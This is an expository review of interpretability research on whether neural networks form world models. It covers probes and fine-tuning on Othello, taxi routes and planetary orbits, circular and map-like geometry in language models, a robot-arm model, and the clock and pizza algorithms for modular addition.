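The researchers suspected that the networks grouped states by which next moves are legal. On the line, for example, the three middle positions allow the same moves, while each end rules one out. They calculated the second score separately for pairs of states with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. Every architecture distinguished states less well when the legal moves were the same. The transformer on Othello scored 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole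 board, it often produced an incorrect board with exactly the same legal moves as the true one.

A network can group states in this way and still distinguish between them. The Manhattan network's codes cluster by legal moves, yet each intersection still has its own code. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal board change its predicted moves, so a network can use a representation for its original task without relying on it when it learns a new task from a few examples.

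The probe may also miss some of what training provides. On Othello, an untrained transformer given the same fine-tuning scored 0.708 and 0.843, no worse than the trained one on either measure. But when the researchers fine-tuned both to judge which colour had more discs, the trained network was 95.6% accurate and the untrained one 75.4%, so training on moves had clearly helped with a task that depends on the board. Across the trained architectures, the probe's scores correlated with performance on such tasks, though much more strongly for some tasks than for others.

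### Absent, unused or erased

A network might fail after fine-tuning because it never contained the relevant structure. It might also contain the structure in a form it can't learn to use from a few examples, or fine-tuning might damage that structure.

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that fine-tuning caused the damage. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the trained network and fitted a linear probe to its activations. They then compared the probe with other methods on 50 out-of-distribution test sets.

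| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 |
| Linear probe on the input coordinates | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

The frozen network therefore contained information about force that a linear probe could not get from the input. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network, individual neurons in its deeper layers tracked speed and distance from the star less closely but tracked mass as well as before. This may be because every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. The fine-tuned network's force predictions for Jupiter had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, as if the Sun repelled the planet.

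Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. The networks predicted the next step of a simulated supernova badly, and a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the gas's internal energy. Fine-tuning a whole network still produced a correlation of 0.71, evidently because the network learned the test task during fine-tuning.

These results make failed transfer weaker evidence of missing structure, but they do not show that the network contains Newton's law. Internò and colleagues fine-tuned at five times the learning rate that Vafa and colleagues had selected, which may have caused more damage than in the original experiment. Their linear probe did poorly on Venus, and for Uranus it misjudged the size of the force by about 70%. The best formula that symbolic regression found for the probe's predictions combined a 1/r² term with a leftover sine term.

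Another reason for caution is that a probe could recover the strength of the force from a network that never used it in its predictions. By Kepler's second law, a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so within a single orbit its angular speed is proportional to the inverse square of its distance from the star, as is the strength of gravity. A network that tracked only angular speed would therefore also contain the strength of the force, up to a constant.

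Fine-tuning does not always destroy what a network has learned. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several orbit-predicting networks using 25 force labels per orbit. They scored the predicted force directions by their cosine similarity to the true ones. A network originally trained only to predict the next token averaged 0.337. Another was trained to predict positions relative to the star and to produce activations that changed predictably as a body moved. It averaged 0.544, although its original training included no force labels. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the difference suggests that success after fine-tuning depends partly on how the original training arranged the information.

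A small test of language models gives another reason not to equate failed transfer with missing knowledge. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked the models to predict the other 440 force values. Most of the predictions were poor. The models had learned from large amounts of text about physics, but the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. They probably failed because they did not apply Newton's law here, rather than because they contained no information about it.

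Vafa and colleagues defend testing transfer because people use general-purpose models as tools for new tasks, and because a probe may find a structure the network does not use. Their experiment is good evidence that Newtonian state did not guide how this network learned new tasks, but it does not settle whether the network uses anything Newtonian to predict positions.

An intervention could address that question. When Beckmann and colleagues edited the taxi's encoded position, the Manhattan network's next move changed to suit the new position. In the circular orbit example, doubling the encoded force should move the predicted position from (0.995, 0.100) to (0.990, 0.100). None of these orbit studies made such an edit.

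### Training choices that favour ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accept that the original network lacked Newton's law and trace the failure to its training. They looked first at its input, in which each of the 7,000 bins had its own token. Each token started with a random code, so the codes for neighbouring bins were at first no more alike than those for distant bins. The network had to learn from the data which bins were close together.

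The trained token codes only partly captured position. Liu and colleagues searched them for a direction that matched each coordinate, and the best matches explained about 86% of the variation. When positions were read along these directions, a circular orbit became four blurred clouds of points. They argue that a network cannot calculate a force that depends on distance without an accurate map of positions, though they acknowledge that the map might exist in a nonlinear form.

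Experiments with a simpler system, a point moving back and forth in one dimension, showed what improves the map. With D training tokens and V bins, the unexplained share of the variation was approximately

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, a network with twice as many bins needs about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map. Longer codes helped only up to about eight numbers.

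Using the coordinates themselves as inputs removes the need to learn a map, but it lets small errors build up when the network predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the next input. In one example, the planet's predicted path soon bore no relation to its orbit. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used coordinates predicted orbits better than those that used bins, whatever the amount of training data. Without noise, the networks that used coordinates could do worse when data were plentiful, which may be why Vafa and colleagues had found that bins worked better.

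Even these networks did not encode Newtonian force by default. The quantities they encoded depended on how many past positions they could use. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the force's strength and components, along with several properties of the ellipse, including its two axes and a vector giving its orientation and eccentricity. For each quantity, they took the best result from any layer.

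| Past positions available | Variation explained: force | Variation explained: ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | about 99.8% |

They call the network given two positions Newtonian and the one given 100 Keplerian. Between these lengths, the networks gradually became more Keplerian as the history grew. They chose two positions because in Newton's mechanics the next state depends only on the current position and velocity, and two successive positions are enough to estimate velocity. With a longer history, a network can fit an ellipse to the past path and continue it.

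The labels may overstate how different the networks are. All the stars in this experiment had the same mass, so position and velocity determined the entire ellipse. In units where the star's mass times G equals 1, the semi-major axis a follows from the distance r and the speed v:

1/a = 2/r − v².

The network with two positions therefore had enough information to work out the ellipse, and the network with 100 had enough to work out the force. The probes show only which quantities are easy to read from each network.

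A high score for force may also follow largely from accurate prediction. Over short steps of length Δt, a planet's acceleration is approximately

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt².

For the circular orbit, the first coordinate gives (0.995 − 2 + 0.995) / 0.1² = −1, which is the star's pull. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next one, a linear probe can combine them to recover the force. To predict accurately from two positions, the network must compute something equivalent to force, but the probe does not show how.

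### Accuracy does not favour Newton's law

The network given the longer history of positions predicted orbits more accurately. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from the last two. Choosing between their networks by accuracy would therefore favor the one that fits ellipses.

The original experiment gave a network no more reason to learn Newton's law than Kepler's laws. Vafa and colleagues ignored the planets' pull on each other and generated each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's position on its ellipse at any time. A network that fitted ellipses perfectly would have made no errors in training, so its predictions could not show whether it had learned Kepler's account or Newton's.

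Better prediction does not guarantee closer agreement even with laws that both accounts share. When Christou and colleagues added a component that calculated how bodies moved relative to each other, the mean squared error in position fell from 0.203 to 0.063. But angular momentum, which should stay constant under Kepler's second law, drifted further from its starting value in orbits predicted with the component (0.608) than in those predicted without it (0.454).

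Liu and colleagues suggest that a network with Newton's mechanism would generalise better to situations radically unlike its training. They did not test this, and their own Newtonian network would fail if the star became heavier. Its two input positions indicate how fast the planet moves but not how strongly the star pulls it, so the network would keep applying the force it learned for the original mass. To adapt, it would need the star's mass as an input or a third position from which to infer the pull.

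## Circles, lines and maps in language and robot models

Unlike the networks that learned Othello, Manhattan and planetary orbits, each from records of a single domain, a language model trains on text about almost everything. Its activations for some groups of related words form recognisable shapes, with months arranged in a circle, years along a curve and cities on a distorted map. These are examples of matching geometry, the second of the four grades. Experiments testing whether models use these shapes have given different results for different tasks.

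### Colours, places and dates

In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour terms with CIELAB, a colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, cite the alignment Abdou and colleagues found as evidence that models can infer some perceptual structure from language alone.

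Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that linear probes could read the latitude and longitude of places, and the dates of historical events, from language models' activations. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that this works even with a fairly small number of principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The coordinates are therefore a prominent part of how these activations differ. But a linear probe uses only the directions that help it predict the coordinates, and the activations for a set of cities may curve in other directions.

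### Adding days on a circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first released in 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange weekdays and months in circles. A circle suits calendar arithmetic because it wraps round. Suppose each weekday has the code (cos θ, sin θ), with Monday at 0° and each later day another 51.4° round. To add some number of days, a network turns the code through the corresponding angle φ:

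cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ.

If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, with Monday at 0°, Saturday is at 257.1°. Adding four days turns this by 205.7° to 462.9°, which is the same position as 102.9°, or Wednesday. A network that numbered the days along a line would go from 5 to 9 and then need to subtract 7. Networks trained on modular addition, which wraps round in the same way, also form circles.

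A model that represents months on a circle might still add in some other way. The title of a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues states that Llama, Meta's family of language models, "uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts". A model that did this could find the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It might represent the answer on the circle, but it would not calculate the answer by moving around the circle.

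### Steering along the curve

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested whether such shapes affect what a model does. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and similar ones about months, letters and ages. They grouped the questions by correct answer and averaged the activations at layer 28 within each group. For the questions about days, this gave one point for each day of the week, and they drew a smooth curve through the points.

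They did the same for the model's outputs. For each question, the model assigns a probability to every weekday, and the researchers added one more entry for all other tokens. When the answer is Friday, the model puts most of the probability on Friday and some on Thursday and Saturday, so the output averages also form a loop. The distance between two outputs p and q was

d(p, q) = (1/√2) √( Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ),

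which is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that do not overlap.

The researchers then edited the activations to go from Monday to Thursday. One edit followed the curve in 50 steps, and another took the straight line between the two days' averages. Along the curve, the most probable answer changed to Tuesday and then Wednesday before reaching Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the midpoint tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more probable than any day. On a perfect circle, the midpoint of this line is only 0.22 of a radius from the centre and between 0.8 and 1.2 radii from all seven days, so it does not closely resemble any of them.

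In the table below, "departure" is the total distance of the edited outputs from the curve of unedited outputs. Its values are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Correlation with output distances, measured along the curve | Correlation with output distances, measured in a straight line | Departure when the edit follows the curve | Departure when the edit cuts across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
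| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

In a reverse experiment, they searched for activations that would make the outputs follow their natural curve. The resulting paths were closer to the activation curve than straight lines were. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the paths scored 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, while straight lines scored 0.42 and 0.24.

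These edits show that the activation at layer 28 controls the answer, and that steering the model along the curve works better than steering it along a straight line. They are weaker evidence that the model uses the arrangement of the days. A network could instead encode the weekdays with seven switches, like the four for the city block, so that all the codes are equally far apart. A curve through these codes in calendar order would have seven equal steps, and distances along it would perfectly match an evenly spaced loop of outputs. An edit from Monday to Thursday along that curve would also pass through the codes for Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas a straight line would skip them. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the points from their knowledge of the calendar, so codes with no circular arrangement could produce much the same results.

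The straight-line correlation is more informative, because it would show no relationship for the switches. The correlation of 0.89 for weekdays supports a real circle, but the 0.36 for ages supports one much less. The experiment also measured how closely edited outputs resembled ordinary ones, not whether the model's accuracy changed as its circle became more distorted. Layer 28 of 32 is late enough that the model has probably worked out most of the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues say that future work should edit the intermediate quantities a model uses to reach its output.

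Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a similar pattern in a smaller Llama model. They gave it long lists of numbers drawn at random from a distribution with a given mean and a standard deviation of 100, and its predictions for the next number came to match that distribution. The activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from 300 towards 700 produced predictions that were centred on 500 but spread too widely, while moving them along the curve kept the standard deviation much closer to 100.

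However, the spread widened when the numbers in the list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The mean of the model's predictions adjusted quickly, but the spread took about 300 tokens to recover. An edit that stays on the researchers' curve thus keeps the spread steady, but it does not follow the path that the model takes when it adjusts to a new mean.

Wurgaft and colleagues also trained a small video model on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which a car builds up momentum to escape a valley. The model predicts the next frame from a frame and an action. Distances along its activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances between outputs, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. The 0.99 correlation means little, because both sets of distances came from the same activations. Instead of using the model's predictions as outputs, the researchers calculated a probability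 for each position from the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position.

The video frames are better evidence. When an edit followed the curve from a position low on the hill to one near the goal, the decoded frames showed the car moving smoothly uphill. When it followed the straight line, the car blurred or its position became ambiguous, and then it jumped to its destination. However, the curve's shape differed somewhat from the track's. It closed into a loop because the wall at one end of the track and the goal at the other had similar activations.

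### Shapes that come from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues argue that many of these shapes come from simple patterns of word use. They studied word embedding models, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based only on how often pairs of words occur near each other. The months form a circle in these models too, even though the models are not trained to calculate dates, such as the date five months from now.

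The models learn roughly how strongly two words i and j are associated:

log( Pᵢⱼ / (Pᵢ Pⱼ) ),

where Pᵢⱼ is the probability of finding them close together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are their separate probabilities. The result is positive if the words occur together more often than chance would predict. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends almost entirely on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because shifting both months by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

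A small example shows how a circle follows. Suppose each season has an association of 1 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.4 with the opposite season. An embedding model looks for lists of numbers whose products reproduce this table: multiplying two seasons' lists entry by entry and adding up should give their association. One solution is

- winter: (0.84, 0, 0.5, 0.22)
- spring: (0, 0.84, 0.5, −0.22)
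- summer: (−0.84, 0, 0.5, 0.22)
- autumn: (0, −0.84, 0.5, −0.22).

For winter and spring the sum is 0 + 0 + 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.2, as required. The first two numbers place the seasons in order round a circle. The third is the same for every season, and the fourth is small and alternates in sign from one season to the next. Karkada and colleagues prove that any table with this symmetry gives coordinates that rise and fall in waves. When association decreases smoothly with distance, the slowest waves are the largest, so plots of the main directions show a clean circle.

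The same reasoning predicts an open curve for a sequence that does not wrap around, such as years. It also explains why linear probes can recover dates and places, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave reduces the error. If the association between places depends mostly on the distance between them, latitude and longitude should be recoverable from word statistics alone. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the mathematics to other symmetries and reproduces a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had found in language models.

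The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from their Wikipedia statistics. They left out May, which is also a common verb. The order can be recovered from how often months occur with other words. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

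Word statistics explain only part of these representations. Karkada and colleagues derived their theory for models that ignore context. In a language model, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle of months becomes rounder as the activations pass through the layers. Hu, Niu and Varma compared 23 models in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). They report that co-occurrence statistics do not fully explain the arrangement of concepts that the models share. They also found that context shifts each concept in its own direction.

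Explaining where a shape comes from does not show whether a model uses it. A network could acquire a circle from the statistics of text and then learn to add days by moving around it. Karkada and colleagues expect models to use geometry acquired this way, and they cite work by Gurnee and colleagues on how a language model decides when to start a new line. That model represents the number of characters as a position along a curve. As Cowley and colleagues describe the finding, some of the model's components align two distant curves before comparing them. If so, part of the network responds to a relation between positions, which meets Artiga's third, stricter definition of structural representation.

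The statistical explanation weakens the common inference that a language model containing the circle uses it for arithmetic. Embedding models that do no arithmetic also contain the circle, so finding it is no evidence of that use. The explanation also makes it hard to tell whether the model is matching the world or word statistics. Williams's proposed test compares the two matches, but for the months the two patterns agree so closely that the test could hardly separate them. Capitals are a better case because the two patterns sometimes differ.

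### Geometry without use

Singh and Chopra compared four language models' representations with human perception, layer by layer. They gave the models short prompts about colours, musical pitches, tastes and emotions, measured how different the activations were for each pair of stimuli, and compared the results with people's similarity judgements. The match was generally weak in early layers, strongest in intermediate ones and weaker again towards the output. Representations of colours formed a circle much like the colour wheel, then lost that shape. The match for taste peaked early and was noisy, while the match for emotion stayed fairly stable in later layers.

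A match that fades could be a by-product, or later layers could have used it without preserving it, as Huang and Chang suggested for the object counts in their network. Singh and Chopra describe their study as descriptive, and they made no edits that could distinguish these possibilities. For colour and pitch, some of the structure was also already in the input. The colour prompts contained codes such as "#9B081A", which specify amounts of red, green and blue, and the pitch prompts gave frequencies in hertz. Li and colleagues' condition for a "learned" world model is meant to exclude such cases.

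*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence that a model can represent the geometry of a domain without being able to use it well. Lepori and colleagues assigned unrelated words to the squares of an imaginary grid, so that "city" might be next to "wing", and wrote out a random walk over the grid as a list of words. Park and colleagues had already shown that, given a long enough walk, a model's activations for the words come to match the grid. Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four open-weight models, for lines as well as grids, and then tested whether the models could use the layout.

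The models reliably produced a valid next word when the walk was at the start of their own reply and they only had to continue it. They performed poorly when the walk was in the user's message and they had to give the next word in a reply, even though the activations matched the grid equally well in both conditions.

A second task required the layout more directly. After the walk, the prompt gave about ten examples of a rule, such as "move two squares down", and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. Accuracy was poor, reaching only about 40% in the better cases on a 4 × 4 grid. Guessing among the neighbours seen in the walk would score 33% on one-step rules. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75% on the same grid, so difficulty with the rule does not fully explain the failures. Activations for words in the examples also matched the grid less well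 than activations for words in the walk, which suggests that the models did not carry the layout over to the new task.

Lepori and colleagues also tested models that write out long chains of reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers examined two Gemini models further, and both scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may have improved.

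Wurgaft and colleagues steered a language model on the same kind of grid, and their edits moved its predicted position along either axis without shifting it along the other. This result need not conflict with the failures above, because they measured predictions about where the walk would go next, the task on which Lepori and colleagues' models also succeeded. The grid in the activations may well help a model continue the walk that produced it, but contribute little when the model has to apply a new rule. The orbit-predicting network similarly failed to apply Newtonian states to new tasks, although fine-tuning may have damaged what it had learned.

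### Seven concepts in a robot

Robots provide a more direct test of reliable action, because their outputs are movements. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines MolmoBot, which controls a simulated robot arm. One part of MolmoBot reads an instruction and camera images. A second part, the action expert, also receives the arm's joint angles and generates the arm's movements. The researchers looked for seven concepts that matter for picking up and placing objects.

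| Concept | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|
| Position of the robot's hand | A three-dimensional space, close to a scale model |
| Position of the target object | Another three-dimensional space of the same kind |
| Distance to the target | Two nearly perpendicular lines, one coarse and one fine |
| Contact with the target | Two clusters |
| Phase of the task | Four clusters, for reaching, grasping, transporting and placing |
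| Angle of the wrist | An open arc |
| Gripper open or closed | Two clusters, separated mainly along one line |

The codes for position resemble their domain far more closely than the codes for Manhattan's intersections. Straight paths through the room remain nearly straight in the activations, and a probe limited to three dimensions explained 92% of the variation in the hand's position and 75% in the target's.

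MolmoBot encodes long and short distances separately, although distance is a single quantity. When the researchers erased 32 directions that encoded distances beyond 15 cm, a probe for those distances dropped from explaining 84% of the variation to almost none, while a probe for shorter distances still explained 71%. They suggest that one direction with limited precision could not serve both the approach, which tolerates rough estimates, and the grasp, which needs accuracy to within a centimetre. An investigator looking for one evenly spaced line would miss this arrangement.

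A wrist's possible orientations form a circle, since a full turn brings it back to where it started. MolmoBot's wrist can turn only 172.8° either way, and in the action expert its angles form an open arc. The ends of the arc are far apart, although the orientations they represent differ by only about 14°. The arc resembles the joint's range of motion rather than the full circle of orientations. The range is what matters for moving the wrist, because a wrist at one end has to turn almost all the way back to reach the other.

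To test whether the robot uses this arc, the researchers shifted the encoded angle by 20° or 40°. The wrist turned in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. When they held the edit in place, the wrist ended up turning by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edited amount. This is what one would expect if the code represents the current angle, because the robot would turn the wrist back to correct the apparent error. If the code were a command, the wrist should have turned in the direction of the edit. An investigator who expected that result would have missed the evidence that the robot uses the code and concluded that the experiment had failed.

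By contrast, when the researchers searched for edits that would reverse the gripper's command to open or close, the edits they found lay mostly along the line that separates the two clusters. Editing only along this line reversed the command but also moved the arm.

MolmoBot's representation of the task's phase failed in an unfamiliar situation. The model does not receive its previous actions as input, so it has to infer the phase from movement. When the researchers froze the arm during a reach, the activations shifted towards "grasp", and the share of steps on which the model commanded the gripper to close rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm while it was placing an object reduced that share by 68 points. The researchers suspect that in the training demonstrations the arm stood still mainly when the gripper was opening or closing. The representation of contact was more robust.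 A probe could still decode it well above chance after the researchers unexpectedly moved the object into or out of the gripper.

Four of the seven concepts were measurable in recordings of real robots, and probes recovered all four in MolmoBot and two other models. The double code for distance appeared in all three models. Results for the wrist were the least consistent, with probes explaining between 52% and 69% of its variation.

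The study distinguishes being able to read a concept from knowing the shape of its activations, and illustrates the difference with the curve

φ(t) = (t, cos t, sin t).

A linear probe can read t perfectly from the first number, but the activations form a helix, so adding the same vector at every point would usually move them off the curve. The researchers caution that a concept can be readable even if its activations are not isomorphic to its domain, and even if the robot does not use the concept. They edited activations only for the wrist and the gripper. The codes for the hand and the target come closest to a scale model of the room, but the researchers did not test whether the robot's movements depend on that resemblance.

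## Networks that behave alike with different internals

MolmoBot's representations of its hand and its target nearly form a scale model of the room, but another network might make the same movements with a badly distorted model. If so, reliable action does not require this kind of resemblance, however common it is. For the simplest networks, one line of algebra proves that the resemblance is not required.

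### The same outputs from different distances

A two-layer linear network turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x and then into an output y = W₂h, where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights. Take any matrix A that has an inverse, and replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The output becomes

W₂A⁻¹AW₁x = W₂W₁x,

so every input produces the same output as before. But every hidden state has changed from h to Ah.

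Suppose a network outputs the price of an apple, a pear or a spoon, and its second layer adds the two numbers in the hidden state, so that W₂ = (1, 1). Let A = diag(10, 1), which multiplies the first number by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The new second layer is (0.1, 1).

| | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state for the apple | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Hidden state for the pear | (2, 1) | (20, 1) |
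| Hidden state for the spoon | (1, 3) | (10, 3) |
| Distance from apple to pear | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from apple to spoon | 2 | 2 |
| Prices | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |

The two networks give the same price for every item, but the apple's nearest neighbour is the pear in the original network and the spoon in the altered one. Someone who compared only these distances might conclude that only the original network groups fruit together.

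The change preserves linear readability. If a probe with weights v reads some quantity from h, a probe with weights vA⁻¹ reads the same quantity from Ah. The change can also preserve matching dynamics. If the original network updates its state by a rule u, the altered network can undo A, apply u and then reapply A, so its states still change in step with the domain. Swapping whole states also has the same effect in both networks, since replacing the apple's code with the spoon's raises the price from 2 to 4 in each. Of the four grades of claim, only matching geometry depends on the choice of A.

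Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, which limits the choice of A. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Rotating the hidden states before ReLU generally gives a different result from rotating them afterward. The stretch in this example gives the same result either way, because ReLU(10z) = 10 × ReLU(z), so the example also works in a ReLU network.

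### When a task fixes the geometry

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every choice of weights that lets a two-layer linear network fit its training data as well as possible. In one example, a network learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They found weights that solve this task while the hidden states, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant, and the hierarchy can't be inferred from the similarities among those states.

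Much of this freedom disappears if the network also has to tolerate random errors in its weights. Errors in the second layer do more damage when the hidden states are large, and errors in the first layer do more damage when the second layer's weights are large. With suitably scaled noise, the expected damage rises with

‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where H contains the hidden states for all the items and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. For the original price network this is 17 + 2 = 19, and for the altered one it is about 612. The lowest possible value is about 10.8. To reach it, a network has to put the three items on a straight line through zero, at distances of 0.86, 1.29 and 1.72, which are proportional to the prices. The line can point in any direction, but the similarities among the items are fixed.

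The pear is now exactly halfway between the apple and the spoon. This geometry matches the task of giving prices but preserves no information about which items are fruit. Even when noise forces a network's geometry to reflect its task, that geometry does not have to resemble the domain as a person would describe it.

Favoring small weights during training, as engineers often do, also fixes the similarities, although they then reflect the inputs as well as the task. Adding noise to the inputs or requiring accuracy on new data does not fix them, because the network's performance in both cases depends only on the product W₂W₁, which is the same for every choice of A.

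Braun and colleagues adjusted the hidden activations of a ReLU network that classifies handwritten digits until the activations for 1,024 images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same digit for every training image. They also altered networks in ways that exactly preserve their outputs, for example by rescaling neurons or adding neurons that have no effect on later layers. The altered networks were as accurate as the originals on new images, but their accuracy fell faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

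The researchers constructed the elephant arrangements deliberately, so they are not evidence that ordinary training produces them. Training that starts from small weights often favours solutions with small weights, which would explain why researchers so often find orderly geometry even though accuracy does not require it.

The same freedom may explain why an animal's neural responses to a stimulus can drift over days or weeks while its behaviour stays the same. In simulations, Braun and colleagues moved a network at random among equivalent solutions. A linear decoder trained at the start soon failed, although the network's outputs had not changed. A new decoder might have succeeded, so the old one's failure does not show that the information was lost.

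### Two ways to add on a circle

Networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, can differ greatly in their internals even when nobody has tampered with them. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of all pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

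The network puts each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It multiplies the sines and cosines of the two angles to find the angle of their sum, using the same identities that would let a language model add days on a circle of weekdays. It then gives each possible answer c a score of about

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is correct. On one circle, the answers at neighbouring angles score almost as well. The network therefore uses five circles with different values of k. Different wrong answers come close on each circle, so the correct answer stands out when the network adds the scores.

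This formula, summed over the five circles, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. The network therefore uses a structural correspondence, in which turning through an angle represents adding a number. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network, and its edits to the weights show that the network depends on these frequencies.

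A network can place numbers on a circle without using this algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two transformers that added perfectly modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs information from different tokens, and used the "clock" algorithm above. The other had constant attention, which cannot multiply its inputs. It also placed numbers on circles, but it used the "pizza" algorithm, which averages the two numbers' points and works with the resulting position inside the circle.

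On a 12-hour clock, 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. Their midpoint is 0.87 of a radius from the centre, at 60°. The midpoint of 10 and 6 is half a radius from the centre, at 240°. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so a network can find the answer by finding the line closest to the midpoint.

The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The sum of 11 and 5 is 4, and the sum of 1 and 7 is 8, but both midpoints are at the centre, where all the lines cross. In the pizza algorithm, the score for an answer is therefore

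|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. A network can compensate by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another.

This difference gave the researchers several ways to tell the algorithms apart.

| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
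|---|---|---|
| How similarly the output responds to changes in the two numbers' codes | 33% | 99% |
| Independence of the correct answer's score from the gap between the numbers (0 to 1) | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

With only one circle left, the constant-attention network was 32.8% accurate and always failed at certain gaps between the numbers. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores on each of three circles, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

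Many networks did not form clean circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to perfect accuracy passed their strict test for circular codes, and among networks with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The circle may be the most common recognisable solution, but networks can evidently add without it.

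### Whether the clock and the pizza are the same

Later work disputes how different the two algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both approximate the Chinese remainder theorem, which can be used to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 8 is the only whole number below 15 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, the neurons for one frequency narrow the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining several frequencies leaves only one candidate.

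Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim about shape. They model the input to each neuron in the first layer after attention as

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂),

where φ₁ and φ₂ are angles that the network learns. If the two angles are equal in every neuron, the activity of all the neurons with one frequency forms a disc, as the pizza algorithm predicts. If the angles are unrelated, the activity forms a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which records the two numbers separately. Adding the two circles that make up the torus gives the disc.

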